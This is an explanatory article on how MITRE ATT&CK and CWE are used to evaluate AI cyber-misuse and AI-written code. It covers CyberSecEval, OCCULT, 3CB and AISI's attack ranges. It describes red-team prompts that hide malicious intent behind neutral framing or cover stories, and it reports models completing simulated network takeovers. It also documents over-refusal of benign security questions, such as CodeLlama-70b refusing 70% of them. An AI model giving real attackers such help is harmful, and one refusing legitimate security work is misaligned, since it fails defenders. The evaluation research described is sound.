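# MITRE ATT&amp;CK and the Common Weakness Enumeration in the assessment of AI cyber-misuse and AI-written code

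## How ATT&amp;CK and CWE are built, and what evaluators use them for

MITRE ATT&CK and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) are public reference catalogues for computer security. ATT&CK describes what attackers do when they break into a computer network and move about inside it. CWE describes the kinds of mistake in software and hardware that make an attack possible. The MITRE Corporation, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains both.

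MITRE did not build ATT&CK or CWE for AI, but evaluators adopted both because people may use language models to carry out attacks or to write code that others then attack. Evaluators usually use ATT&CK to study the help a model gives attackers, and CWE to study the code it writes. The meaning of their results depends a good deal on how MITRE compiles the catalogues and on which part of the test relies on them.

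### ATT&CK

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces ATT&CK to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 in a working part of its own corporate network. One team imitated real hacking groups and another tried to detect it, assuming the intruder was already inside the network. Success meant detecting documented attacker behaviour, so both teams needed a shared list of those behaviours. MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE added macOS, Linux and mobile devices in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

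ATT&CK is organized as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in, stealing passwords or moving to another machine. The techniques listed under a tactic are ways of reaching that goal. For example, the Persistence tactic, keeping a foothold, includes the technique Pre-OS Boot, in which the attacker's code loads before the operating system does. Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Pre-OS Boot had three when MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020, one for malicious boot code and two for tampered firmware. Each technique has an ID such as T1190, and sub-techniques add three digits, as in T1505.001. A technique can appear under several tactics, since one action may serve several goals, but each sub-technique belongs to only one technique.

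The most concrete layer is the procedure, the particular way a known group or piece of malware carried out a technique. Each technique's page gives examples of procedures and cites the reports behind them. Strom and colleagues give the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that ships with Windows, to take login credentials from a machine's memory. That procedure falls under three entries: using the scripting tool, running inside another program, and stealing the credentials.

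According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and links them to 178 attacker groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate, smaller matrices. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release about every six months. The set of tactics can change between releases, so a study coded to version 18 uses the 14 tactics listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

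ATT&CK is supposed to list behaviour observed in attacks, not everything an attacker might conceivably try. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations", but some entries rest on weaker evidence. Strom and colleagues sort the evidence for an entry into four grades. The best is behaviour that public sources report from real intrusions. Below it come behaviour that only non-public sources report, and behaviour that attackers are probably using although reports of it are missing or incomplete. The weakest is published research by professional testers that no known attacker has used. MITRE's curators admit such work at their discretion, since attackers have adopted published techniques before.

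An entry is therefore decent evidence that a behaviour occurs in the real world, but poor evidence of how common it is, because, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An entry also doesn't show how hard the behaviour is. The fields they list for a technique cover the platform, the permissions an attacker needs, and ways to detect or prevent it, but not skill or effort. This matters for AI because evaluators worry most about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than without it, and uplift depends heavily on how hard the task was to begin with.

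Strom and colleagues also warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to learn about the network, so it falls under the technique System Network Configuration Discovery. Technicians also run it routinely, so an alarm on every use would be useless. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refused to explain the command would protect nobody, even though the request matches an ATT&CK entry.

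The same action can count as different ATT&CK techniques depending on its purpose. Deleting files to cover tracks is one technique and deleting them to do damage is another, even if the commands are identical. Someone mapping an incident can look at what happened next to judge the purpose, but someone mapping a chatbot request often has only the request to go on.

MITRE also keeps a related catalogue called ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. Attacks that people carry out with the help of AI fall under ATT&CK.

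### CWE

CWE is older than ATT&CK; MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) marked CWE's twentieth anniversary as a public project in September 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors CWE, and companies, universities and government bodies contribute to it. The list covered only software until version 4.0 added hardware, as CISA's *New CWE List of Common Security Weaknesses* (2020) announced.

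MITRE released the current version, CWE 5.0, on 28 October 2026. Of its 1,477 entries, 956 are weaknesses. Others organise the list. Views arrange or filter the entries, and groupings collect entries that have something in common. Groupings were called "categories" until version 5.0, but readers kept confusing that term with "class", which means something different in CWE. Older papers that mention "CWE categories" may mean groupings, classes or simply any CWE numbers. MITRE also issued the release as version 4.21 for tools that still read the old data format, so both version numbers will be in use for some time.

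People often use "weakness", "vulnerability" and "CVE" interchangeably, but the terms have separate meanings here. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A weakness is thus a type of mistake, of which a vulnerability is one exploitable instance. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities can stem from the same weakness. GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 28,436 vulnerability records that refer to SQL injection.

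CWE arranges weaknesses in four levels of abstraction. MITRE's *CWE-89* puts SQL injection, in which a program lets outside input change a command to its database, at the base level. A base weakness is mostly independent of any one technology but detailed enough for somebody to work out how to detect and prevent it. CWE-564, a variant below CWE-89, is SQL injection in programs that use Hibernate, a software library for working with databases. CWE-943, a class above CWE-89, covers the same sort of mistake in data queries generally. Pillars are the most abstract entries. MITRE's example of a pillar, from another branch, is Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682), which names a mistake without specifying where in the program it occurs or what it affects.

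The number of weaknesses counted depends on the level used, so a study that reports ten kinds at the class level may have found many more at the base level. A weakness can also have different parents in different views of the tree. The parent of CWE-89 is CWE-943 in the view MITRE built for researchers, but CWE-74, injection in general, in the simplified view for labelling published vulnerabilities. Two studies could therefore group identical findings differently and publish different tables.

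One flaw can also involve more than one weakness. An integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. If that number was the amount of memory to reserve, the program may reserve too little and then write past the end of the reserved memory, which is a buffer overflow. MITRE calls such a sequence a chain, and this one is common enough to have its own number, CWE-680. An evaluator who allows only one label per flaw has to decide whether to record the cause, the result or the chain.

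CWE contains nearly a thousand weaknesses, so many people start from the CWE Top 25, a ranking that MITRE publishes periodically. When MITRE announced the 2021 edition, it called the ranking a "demonstrative list" of the most widespread and critical weaknesses. In the 2025 edition, cross-site scripting came first, SQL injection second and cross-site request forgery third, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. (Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers, and request forgery makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended.) SecurityWeek's headline uses "vulnerabilities" where MITRE's own title has "weaknesses", a common slip. The list ranks types of mistake, not individual flaws, by a formula that uses vulnerability records.

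The cutoff at rank 25 is arbitrary. With the 2024 edition, MITRE (2024) announced a companion list of weaknesses "on the cusp" that had not made the Top 25 but that it thought readers should know about. A code test limited to the Top 25 omits these and all lower-ranked weaknesses.

### One flaw in both catalogues

An online shop's search code might paste the customer's words directly into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Because those words become part of the command, a customer who types fragments of SQL can change what it does and perhaps read other people's orders. This mistake is CWE-89, and the code contains it from the start, whether or not anyone ever attacks the shop. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which keeps the customer's words separate from the command.

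Suppose the search box belongs to a software package that many shops run, and a researcher reports the flaw. The flaw in that package gets a CVE number, and the CVE record lists its type as CWE-89.

Finally, somebody uses the flaw to get into a shop's network. This is conduct, and it falls under ATT&CK technique T1190, *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, which MITRE defines as an attempt to exploit a weakness in an internet-facing host or system to gain first access to a network.

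ATT&CK deliberately has no technique called SQL injection. Strom and colleagues used the case to show how to decide on new entries. They reasoned that SQL injection exploits a fault in badly written software, and that an attacker who uses it to break in is doing much the same thing as one who exploits some other fault in a public website. They therefore folded it into T1190 and referred readers to CWE for the details. The text of T1190, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application*, also refers readers to the CWE Top 25 for common web flaws.

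ATT&CK and CWE numbers do not map one-to-one, however. T1190 covers every sort of software bug as well as misconfigurations, so many CWE entries lead to it. SQL injection can also lead to other techniques. MITRE's *TID-320*, a page from its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, links SQL injection to both T1190 and T1505.001, which covers the abuse of procedures stored in a database, and gives the Stuxnet malware as an example. Many ATT&CK techniques also require no faulty code. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password is using the technique Valid Accounts, even if the login page works correctly.

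CWE describes weaknesses in code, while ATT&CK describes how attackers behave. A model can write an SQL injection flaw (CWE-89) into a shop's search page without attacking anyone, and one that helps somebody break into a system may still write secure code for everyone else. Evidence about one of these failings is therefore at best weak evidence about the other, even when studies of both mention SQL injection.

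### Selection, scoring and reporting

Evaluators can use a catalogue to select test cases (which requests to make, or which pieces of code to ask for), to decide what counts as a failure when scoring, or to group results when reporting, for instance by tactic or by CWE number. A test described as "based on ATT&CK" or "covering the Top 25" could rely on the catalogue for any of these purposes, and quite often for only one.

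Suppose a team writes ten prompts for each of the 15 Enterprise tactics in ATT&CK, gives all 150 to a chatbot, and judges whether each answer would help an attacker. The team uses the tactics to organize its prompts and results table, but it has to write its own scoring rule because no ATT&CK entry contains a threshold at which an explanation becomes dangerous help. Another team could use the same prompts with a stricter rule and publish a very different failure rate under the same tactic names.

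A code test may instead use CWE to score results but not to choose tasks. For example, an evaluator might ask a model for 200 everyday programs, then run a scanner whose rules carry CWE numbers and count any match as a failure. Strictly, the scanner's rules determine the score, and they will cover only part of the CWE list. Similarly, in a study of real attacks, the attackers have in effect chosen the cases, and the analyst uses ATT&CK afterwards to describe what they did.

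There are good reasons to keep these uses apart. Both catalogues are lists, which makes it easy to select test items from them, but writing one prompt per technique gives looking up network settings the same weight as wiping a disk. It also limits the test to behaviour that people have already documented, and an AI system might make practical something that no attacker has bothered with so far. For code, an evaluator who picks tasks because a certain weakness is likely to appear in them will measure how well a model avoids that weakness. That is worth knowing, but the failure rate is a poor guide to how the model performs in everyday programming.

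An evaluator who uses the same CWE number to choose a task and score the resulting code will miss other weaknesses. If the task is to write a search page and the evaluator checks only for SQL injection, a program with a safe query will pass even if an administrator's password is written into its source code.

Reporting is the easiest use, and it helps because security teams already think in these terms. MITRE cites a 2022 survey by an independent analyst in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. But readers may infer more from a familiar label than the test showed. For example, "40% on lateral movement" may mean only that the model agreed to answer four of ten questions about lateral movement, but readers could take it as a measure of how well the model moves through a network.

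### Errors in the scoring

A test with thousands of outputs needs automatic scoring. Evaluators usually score code with static analysis, which searches for insecure patterns without running the program. They often score written answers with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Both methods produce errors, which evaluators describe using precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that are flagged.

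Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and 20 of them are open to SQL injection. A static analyser flags 25 programs, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Ten of its flags, or two in five, are false alarms, and it misses five real cases. A paper that reported the analyser's output unchecked would give a failure rate of 25%, when the true rate is 20%. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, which can make the analyser look more accurate than it is.

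According to the CWE glossary, automatic code analysis may miss faults in business logic, because the program does nothing visibly wrong and only somebody who knows the rules of the business can recognise the fault. A shop that lets a customer redeem the same voucher twice could be an example. An evaluator can go further with an executed security test, which runs the code and checks whether an attack on it works, but this covers only the attacks somebody thought to try.

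A judge model's precision also depends on the share of harmful answers in what it judges. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. Model A gives 200 answers, of which 40 are harmful. The judge flags 36 of those and 16 of the other 160, so its precision is 36 out of 52, about 69%. Model B also gives 200 answers, but only 10 are harmful. The judge flags 9 of those and 19 of the other 190, so its precision drops to 9 out of 28, about 32%. Model A gives four times as many harmful answers as Model B, but the judge flags 26% of Model A's answers and 14% of Model B's, a difference of less than double. An evaluator who checks the judge against human graders on one model's answers cannot assume that its precision will be the same for the next model, especially if that model refuses more often.

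## Prompt tests: will a model help with a request drawn from ATT&amp;CK?

The simplest way to test a language model with ATT&CK is to ask it for help with behaviours from the catalogue and count how often it complies. In *From Text to MITRE Techniques*, Charan, Chunduri and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for code for the ten techniques most common in malware from 2022, and both eventually produced some. A test this small can show that a problem exists, but comparing models requires far more prompts and a way to grade thousands of answers.

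### CyberSecEval's ATT&CK test

Meta published a larger test in December 2023 as part of CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models that also scans the code they write for insecure patterns. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, started from sentence fragments that security professionals had written by hand. Some fragments introduce the person asking, for instance as a security analyst. Others frame the request, perhaps as a simulation, and the rest name an attacker behaviour. The team joined these in every combination and had a language model, Llama-70b-chat, reword the results to make them more varied and complex. This gave 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories based on ATT&CK.

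The categories are reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration (getting data out of the network). The test leaves out four of the 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time, including Impact, which includes encrypting a victim's files for ransom. A model could therefore help with the most damaging step of a ransomware attack without affecting its score.

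The model under test answers each prompt three times. A program first checks whether the answer is a refusal. If not, Llama-70b-chat describes what the answer would mean for a cyberattack, and a second model, CodeLlama-13b, uses both texts to classify the answer as malicious or not. An answer counts as helpful if it addresses the request directly and contributes significantly to it, with code or advice. Nobody runs the code. The final score is the share of all answers marked as helpful to an attacker.

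Bhatt and colleagues checked the grading by reading 465 randomly chosen answers themselves. They found a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%, so about one in 17 flagged answers was harmless, and the procedure missed about one in six harmful ones.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, the procedure marked 52% of answers as helpful to an attacker (the paper's summary gives 53%). The precision and recall above imply a true rate of roughly 58%, because the procedure missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged. Models specialised in programming complied more often than general ones, perhaps because they were more capable or had received less safety training. The models complied least with requests about evasion and execution, and more often with requests about reconnaissance and discovery, which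 are easier to read as innocent.

The judge's 94% precision would fall for a model that rarely gives harmful answers. If a model gave them 5% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would mark about 11% of its answers as harmful. The real figure might be lower, since plain refusals are easy to recognise. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the judge with a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a detailed rubric. *MiST* (2026), a study of models specialised in cybersecurity, adopted the *PurpCode* judge for the ATT&CK prompts to reduce false positives.

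A newer judge model may still grade answers poorly. Young and Moody (2026) report in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that Llama-3.3-70B agreed with expert labels on only about 69% of a sample of 300 answers in MalwareBench, another test of malicious-code requests. They reviewed 13 collections of such prompts, including CyberSecEval's, and none included a statistic on how well human graders agreed with each other about refusals. It is therefore hard to know whether a second group of experts reading Meta's 465 answers would also have arrived at 94%.

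### False refusals

A model can get a perfect score on the ATT&CK test by refusing everything. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a second set of prompts, made up of harmless questions about cybersecurity, including defence, that could sound malicious. The false refusal rate is the percentage of these prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones.

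The team reran the ATT&CK prompts in March and April 2024, and average compliance fell from 52% to 28%. They took this as a sign that developers were paying more attention to the problem, although the two rounds did not cover the same set of models. They singled out CodeLlama-70b-Instruct, which refused attack requests nearly as often as the best models, unlike the rest of its family. But it also refused 70% of the benign prompts, while several other models stayed below 15%. Tests using only the attack prompts would have made it look like a success for safety training, even though a network administrator with ordinary questions would have found it close to useless.

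Some researchers still report how often a model responds safely but not how often it refuses legitimate requests. In *MiST*, the share of safe responses on the ATT&CK prompts rose from 75.8% for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 89.8% and 85.3% for two versions trained for cybersecurity. Because the safety evaluation gives no false refusal rate, the rise could mean that training improved the models' judgement, or that it made them more reluctant to help in general, which would be a drawback in a tool for security staff.

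Meta now uses other tests, but it still measures wrongful refusals alongside misuse. The scorecards in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) omit CyberSecEval's ATT&CK test but include one called Cyber Misuse Chat. In that test, attempts at misuse succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, and the model refused 5.7% of benign requests. The figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 31.6% and 0.1%. Misuse succeeded much less often against Meta's model, but the model also refused far more legitimate requests. The scores don't show how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer.

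ATT&CK still appears in these scorecards through Poly-Guard Bench, a public collection of harmful requests. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a study that rebuilt the cybersecurity portion of that benchmark, lists ATT&CK as one of its five groups of prompts, alongside malware, phishing, CVEs and code interpreter misuse.

### Questions an attacker might really ask

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that the prompts in many of these tests are very different from what attackers type. An attacker in the middle of an intrusion is more likely to ask why a script isn't saving its output than to say they plan to rob a company.

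The 100 prompts were written by hand, and each asks for one small task within a common ATT&CK technique. They specify details such as the operating system or programming language, as a real user would, and leave out the malicious purpose. Some add a cover story. Each prompt also has an "intent", a version that reveals the purpose. The paper lists eight tactics that the prompts cover: reconnaissance, execution, persistence, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, collection, and command and control. Its table also assigns 16 prompts to privilege escalation, and none to initial access or lateral movement. The selection favoured techniques whose answers could be checked automatically, so the coverage partly reflects what is easy to grade.

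CyberSecEval's judges decide whether an answer looks helpful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda instead checked whether answers were correct, either by looking for text that a right answer should contain or by running the model's script in an isolated environment. They acknowledge that text matching can reject a valid answer. They also tested the same models on 100 of the ATT&CK prompts from CyberSecEval 2. The table gives their results.

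| Model | Complied with CyberSecEval prompts | Complied with stated intents | Complied with neutral prompts | Answered neutral prompts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

GPT-4 refused about a third of the requests that revealed their purpose and one in a hundred of the neutral ones. So a model that usually refuses openly malicious prompts may still give similar help to someone who doesn't reveal their purpose. But the neutral prompts also contain more technical detail, which may explain part of the difference.

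Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't conclude that the models should have refused. Many of the prompts have innocent uses. For example, people wipe disks beyond recovery for privacy, while attackers do it to cause damage. A model given only one question often can't distinguish the two, and refusing would frequently be an overreaction.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate chatbot help with small tasks as a moderate risk despite the 90% compliance, because it speeds up people who already know what they are doing but does not enable a complete novice to carry out a whole attack. Risk assessors ask what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad it would be, and a test of a model's answers covers only the first question and part of the second. Criminals are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, takes little skill to use or helps them avoid detection.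 The harm depends on who those criminals are, and on whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people attack who could not have done so before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda weigh these factors qualitatively.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. FBI complaint figures showed no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made fluent emails easy to produce. Another organisation's count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly that year, apparently because a provider of free domain names had shut down. These figures suggest that the difficulty of writing emails had not been holding scammers back, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

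Their argument that compliance needs this further evidence seems only partly right to me if it stops at a "moderate" rating. That rating rests on judgement, because they did not compare attackers with a chatbot to attackers without one.

The rating also concerns models from 2024. By July 2026, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without its safeguards, met the company's threshold for high cybersecurity risk.

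### From a compliant answer to an attack

A model that complies with a request carrying an ATT&CK number has helped an attack only if the person asking was attacking something. The request's ATT&CK number is not enough to determine this, since administrators and intruders often run the same commands. A developer who can see a user's history has more information about the user's intent. Meta describes analysing long-term patterns of activity as well as refusing individual requests. *Feyospace-v1* reports that testing of Claude Fable 5 could not be completed because repeated attempts to send the benchmark's prompts quickly led to account suspension. A compliance rate calculated from separate prompts does not measure this kind of protection.

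To help an attacker, an answer also has to work. GPT-4 complied with 99% of the neutral prompts but got only 52% right. Young and Moody describe a similar gap in JAWS-Bench, a test of coding agents, which are models that can write and run code over many steps. The agents accepted 61% of malicious plain-text requests on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. A faulty answer can still help somebody who knows enough to repair it or ask again, but CyberSecEval's test does not measure this because it consists of single questions.

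Even a correct answer may add little to what a search engine could turn up, because most ATT&CK behaviour is publicly documented. A chatbot may still save time or adapt general instructions to a particular system. To measure that uplift, evaluators would need to know how well people do with the tools they already have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend such a baseline, but neither their test nor CyberSecEval's includes one.

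An average compliance rate can also hide what a model helped with. Suppose that, of CyberSecEval's 1,000 prompts, one model complies with only 90 on discovery and 90 on reconnaissance, and another with only 90 on lateral movement and 90 on exfiltration. Both have a compliance rate of 18%, but the first may have done little more than explain how to list the machines on a network, while the second has helped with breaking into more machines and stealing data. Publishing results by category would show this difference, though a single category can also contain both trivial and serious requests.

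Refusal rates also depend on whether a prompt asks for an explanation or for code. Young and Moody cite an unpublished study of their own in which 13 coding models almost always refused to explain harmful topics but refused matching requests for code less often. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Two tests that mix explanations and code in different proportions could therefore give the same model very different scores.

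### The case for prompt tests

Prompt tests are easy to repeat. Testing another model on CyberSecEval's ATT&CK prompts means collecting and grading 3,000 answers, and Meta released the materials for anyone to use. A developer can run the test after each round of training to see whether the model has become more willing to help attackers. *MiST* used the test this way, giving the same prompts to the original model and two models derived from it, and grading all the answers with the same judge. This makes the comparison between the models more trustworthy than any of the three percentages on its own.

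Another argument favors testing widely before anyone knows which abilities will matter. A task that attackers ignore today may become attractive if costs or technology change, and broad tests could give early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier. Meta reports a success rate of 48.4% for attacks on GPT-5.5 in Poly-Guard Bench, while *Feyospace-v1* reports 0.4% for single prompts and 2.4% for longer conversations on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may well be safer, but the tests also differed. Meta has not published exactly how it selected its prompts, so the Feyospace team had another language model choose 500. The team also warns against comparing hosted models with openly released ones, because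 the hosted models had their providers' safeguards and the others had none.

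## Knowledge and hands-on tests of attack capability

A model that agrees to help with an attack may not be able to carry one out. Evaluators measure this ability by asking the model questions with known answers or by letting it work on a computer as an agent. An agent needs scaffolding, which is the code and tools that pass the model's commands to the computer, return the output and let the model continue over many steps.

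### OCCULT

MITRE has its own project for testing what language models can do as attackers. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for designing such tests and tried it with three test sets of their own.

Each test case is classified by capability area, the model's role, and how much reasoning it requires. The capability area is the part of an attack that the case concerns, and it corresponds to ATT&CK tactics such as lateral movement. The model may answer a human operator's questions, work with other attack software, or act alone. The reasoning can include planning and adapting to what happens. Role and reasoning distinguish a quiz question from a live exercise on the same tactic, which an ATT&CK label alone does not.

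The best-known question set is the multiple-choice Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL). A specialist in simulated attacks writes a scenario, and software changes details such as user names and network addresses so that models can't rely on memorised answers. In one scenario, an attacker works towards control of a company's Windows network. Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024), in *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, say TACTL covers 46 techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* describes a version with 44 techniques and 30 questions. Some questions in that version must therefore count towards several techniques, so one wrong answer can lower the score on all of them. There is also little evidence for any single technique, because the scale on the team's 2024 chart of results by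 technique ends at seven answers.

In 2024 the models averaged 70%. They did well on questions about gathering information on a victim's network and badly on questions about guessing passwords by brute force. By early 2025, according to Cyber Security News, DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions correctly and Mixtral 8x22B got 60% right. On TACTL-183, a longer version of the test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o 85.2%. The models still averaged below 50% on two narrow techniques for obtaining account passwords.

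High marks in a multiple-choice test show that a model can recognise a good answer among several, which is easier than producing one. The OCCULT team made a similar point, quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*: "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient."

The second set, BloodHound Equivalency, compares a model with BloodHound, an open-source program that maps how an attacker could get from one account to another in Active Directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The team generates a fictional directory and asks the model 12 plain-English questions that BloodHound can answer. The score depends on how much the model's answers overlap with BloodHound's. Llama 3.1-405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets and scored 35% on one of the harder questions. A low score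 is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can run BloodHound instead.

In the third set, the model acts as an attacker inside CyberLayer, a simulated network with more than 60 possible actions modelled on real tools. In one scenario, the model must get from one machine to another specific machine without guidance, and each model has 15 runs. Llama 3.1-70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender could find, while Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200. A table of ATT&CK techniques would show the same result for both models, although Command R+ would be much easier to catch. Cyber Security News reports that the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators.

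In interviews for Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* in August 2025, team members said they planned to test more models and publish the findings. No OCCULT scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to have appeared, so the framework is more useful as a test design than as a source of results.

### The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested models on practical tasks instead of questions. The team used ATT&CK as a list of the skills an attacker might need and wrote 15 challenges to cover a sample of them, each based on one technique. All the challenges were new, so that the solutions could not have appeared in the models' training data, and the team kept the four hardest private.

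In each challenge, the agent types commands into a terminal connected to an isolated set of machines. It must obtain a "flag", a secret string that it either finds or receives from the system after completing the task. Checking a string is much more reliable than asking a judge model whether an answer looks harmful. But the flag only shows that the agent reached the goal. The challenges are designed to allow more than one route, so an agent may succeed without using the technique that the challenge is labeled with.

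The team says the challenges cover all 14 tactics, but it lists only 13, omitting Resource Development, the preparation of tools and accounts before an attack. The difference seems to come from a challenge in which the agent creates a digital signing key and signs a program with it. The team lists this challenge under Defense Evasion but labels it in the results as T1587, a Resource Development technique. The benchmark covers all 14 tactics only if the second label is accepted. Even then, 15 challenges are a small sample of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques in the version of ATT&CK that the team used.

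Each challenge also covers only a small part of its category. For Initial Access, the agent must deceive someone by email but knows beforehand that this target opens every link. The task therefore tests the technical set-up and hardly tests persuasion, which is usually the hard part. For Exfiltration, the agent downloads a large file over a slow connection and calculates a checksum. An agent could do this perfectly without knowing how to get data past a company's monitoring.

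The team ran 14 models in 80 configurations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, and the smaller open models failed most of the challenges. The interface strongly affected some models' results. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with commands in XML than in JSON, while Claude 3 Opus performed about equally well with both. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly because their safety filters stopped them, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability.

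Because of this variation, the team counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded once, in any configuration, reasoning that a determined attacker would also try many set-ups and keep the best. This is sensible for judging risk, but it makes the result depend on the number of attempts, which ranged from 10 to 228 for the best configurations. A model with a 2% chance of success per run has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 228.

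### From single tasks to whole attacks

Models can do well on separate tasks and still fail when they have to combine them. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) gives figures from a competition that the training company Hack The Box held in April 2025. AI teams did about as well as the 403 human teams on the easy, one-step challenges, solving 19 of 20, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching a product for testing AI agents.

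Meta found a similar weakness a year earlier. In the autonomous test in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Llama 3 models got through the reconnaissance stage of an attack but failed at the later stages. Dividing the attack into stages shows where the models got stuck, which a single pass or fail would not. But a model that can't break into a machine can't attempt the stages that follow, so failure there may reflect a lack of opportunity rather than a lack of skill. Evaluators can find out which by starting some runs at a later stage.

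The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks with a sequence of weaknesses to exploit. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with four sections and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

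*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model tries to take sensitive data from a protected database. The model has to explore the network, steal login credentials and move between machines, using what it learns at each stage to continue to the next. Evaluators record how far it gets even if it doesn't finish.

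In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead comes from the three complete runs, which total 96 steps. The other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had soon completed the range too, in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later reported 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, because each figure comes from only ten runs. For a model that completes 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

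These accounts report results by steps and milestones, described in ordinary terms without ATT&CK technique numbers. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows the milestones running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. Terms such as "reconnaissance" and "lateral movement" match ATT&CK tactics, so a reader can roughly place the milestones in the matrix, but not the 32 individual steps. Technique numbers would help a company compare the steps where models fail with the attacks its own defences can detect. They would not change the main result, which is whether the model gets the data.

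### Zero Energy

By December 2026 two models had solved "Zero Energy", a much harder range that AISI built with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, without deliberately building in an attack route. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The model receives only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems.

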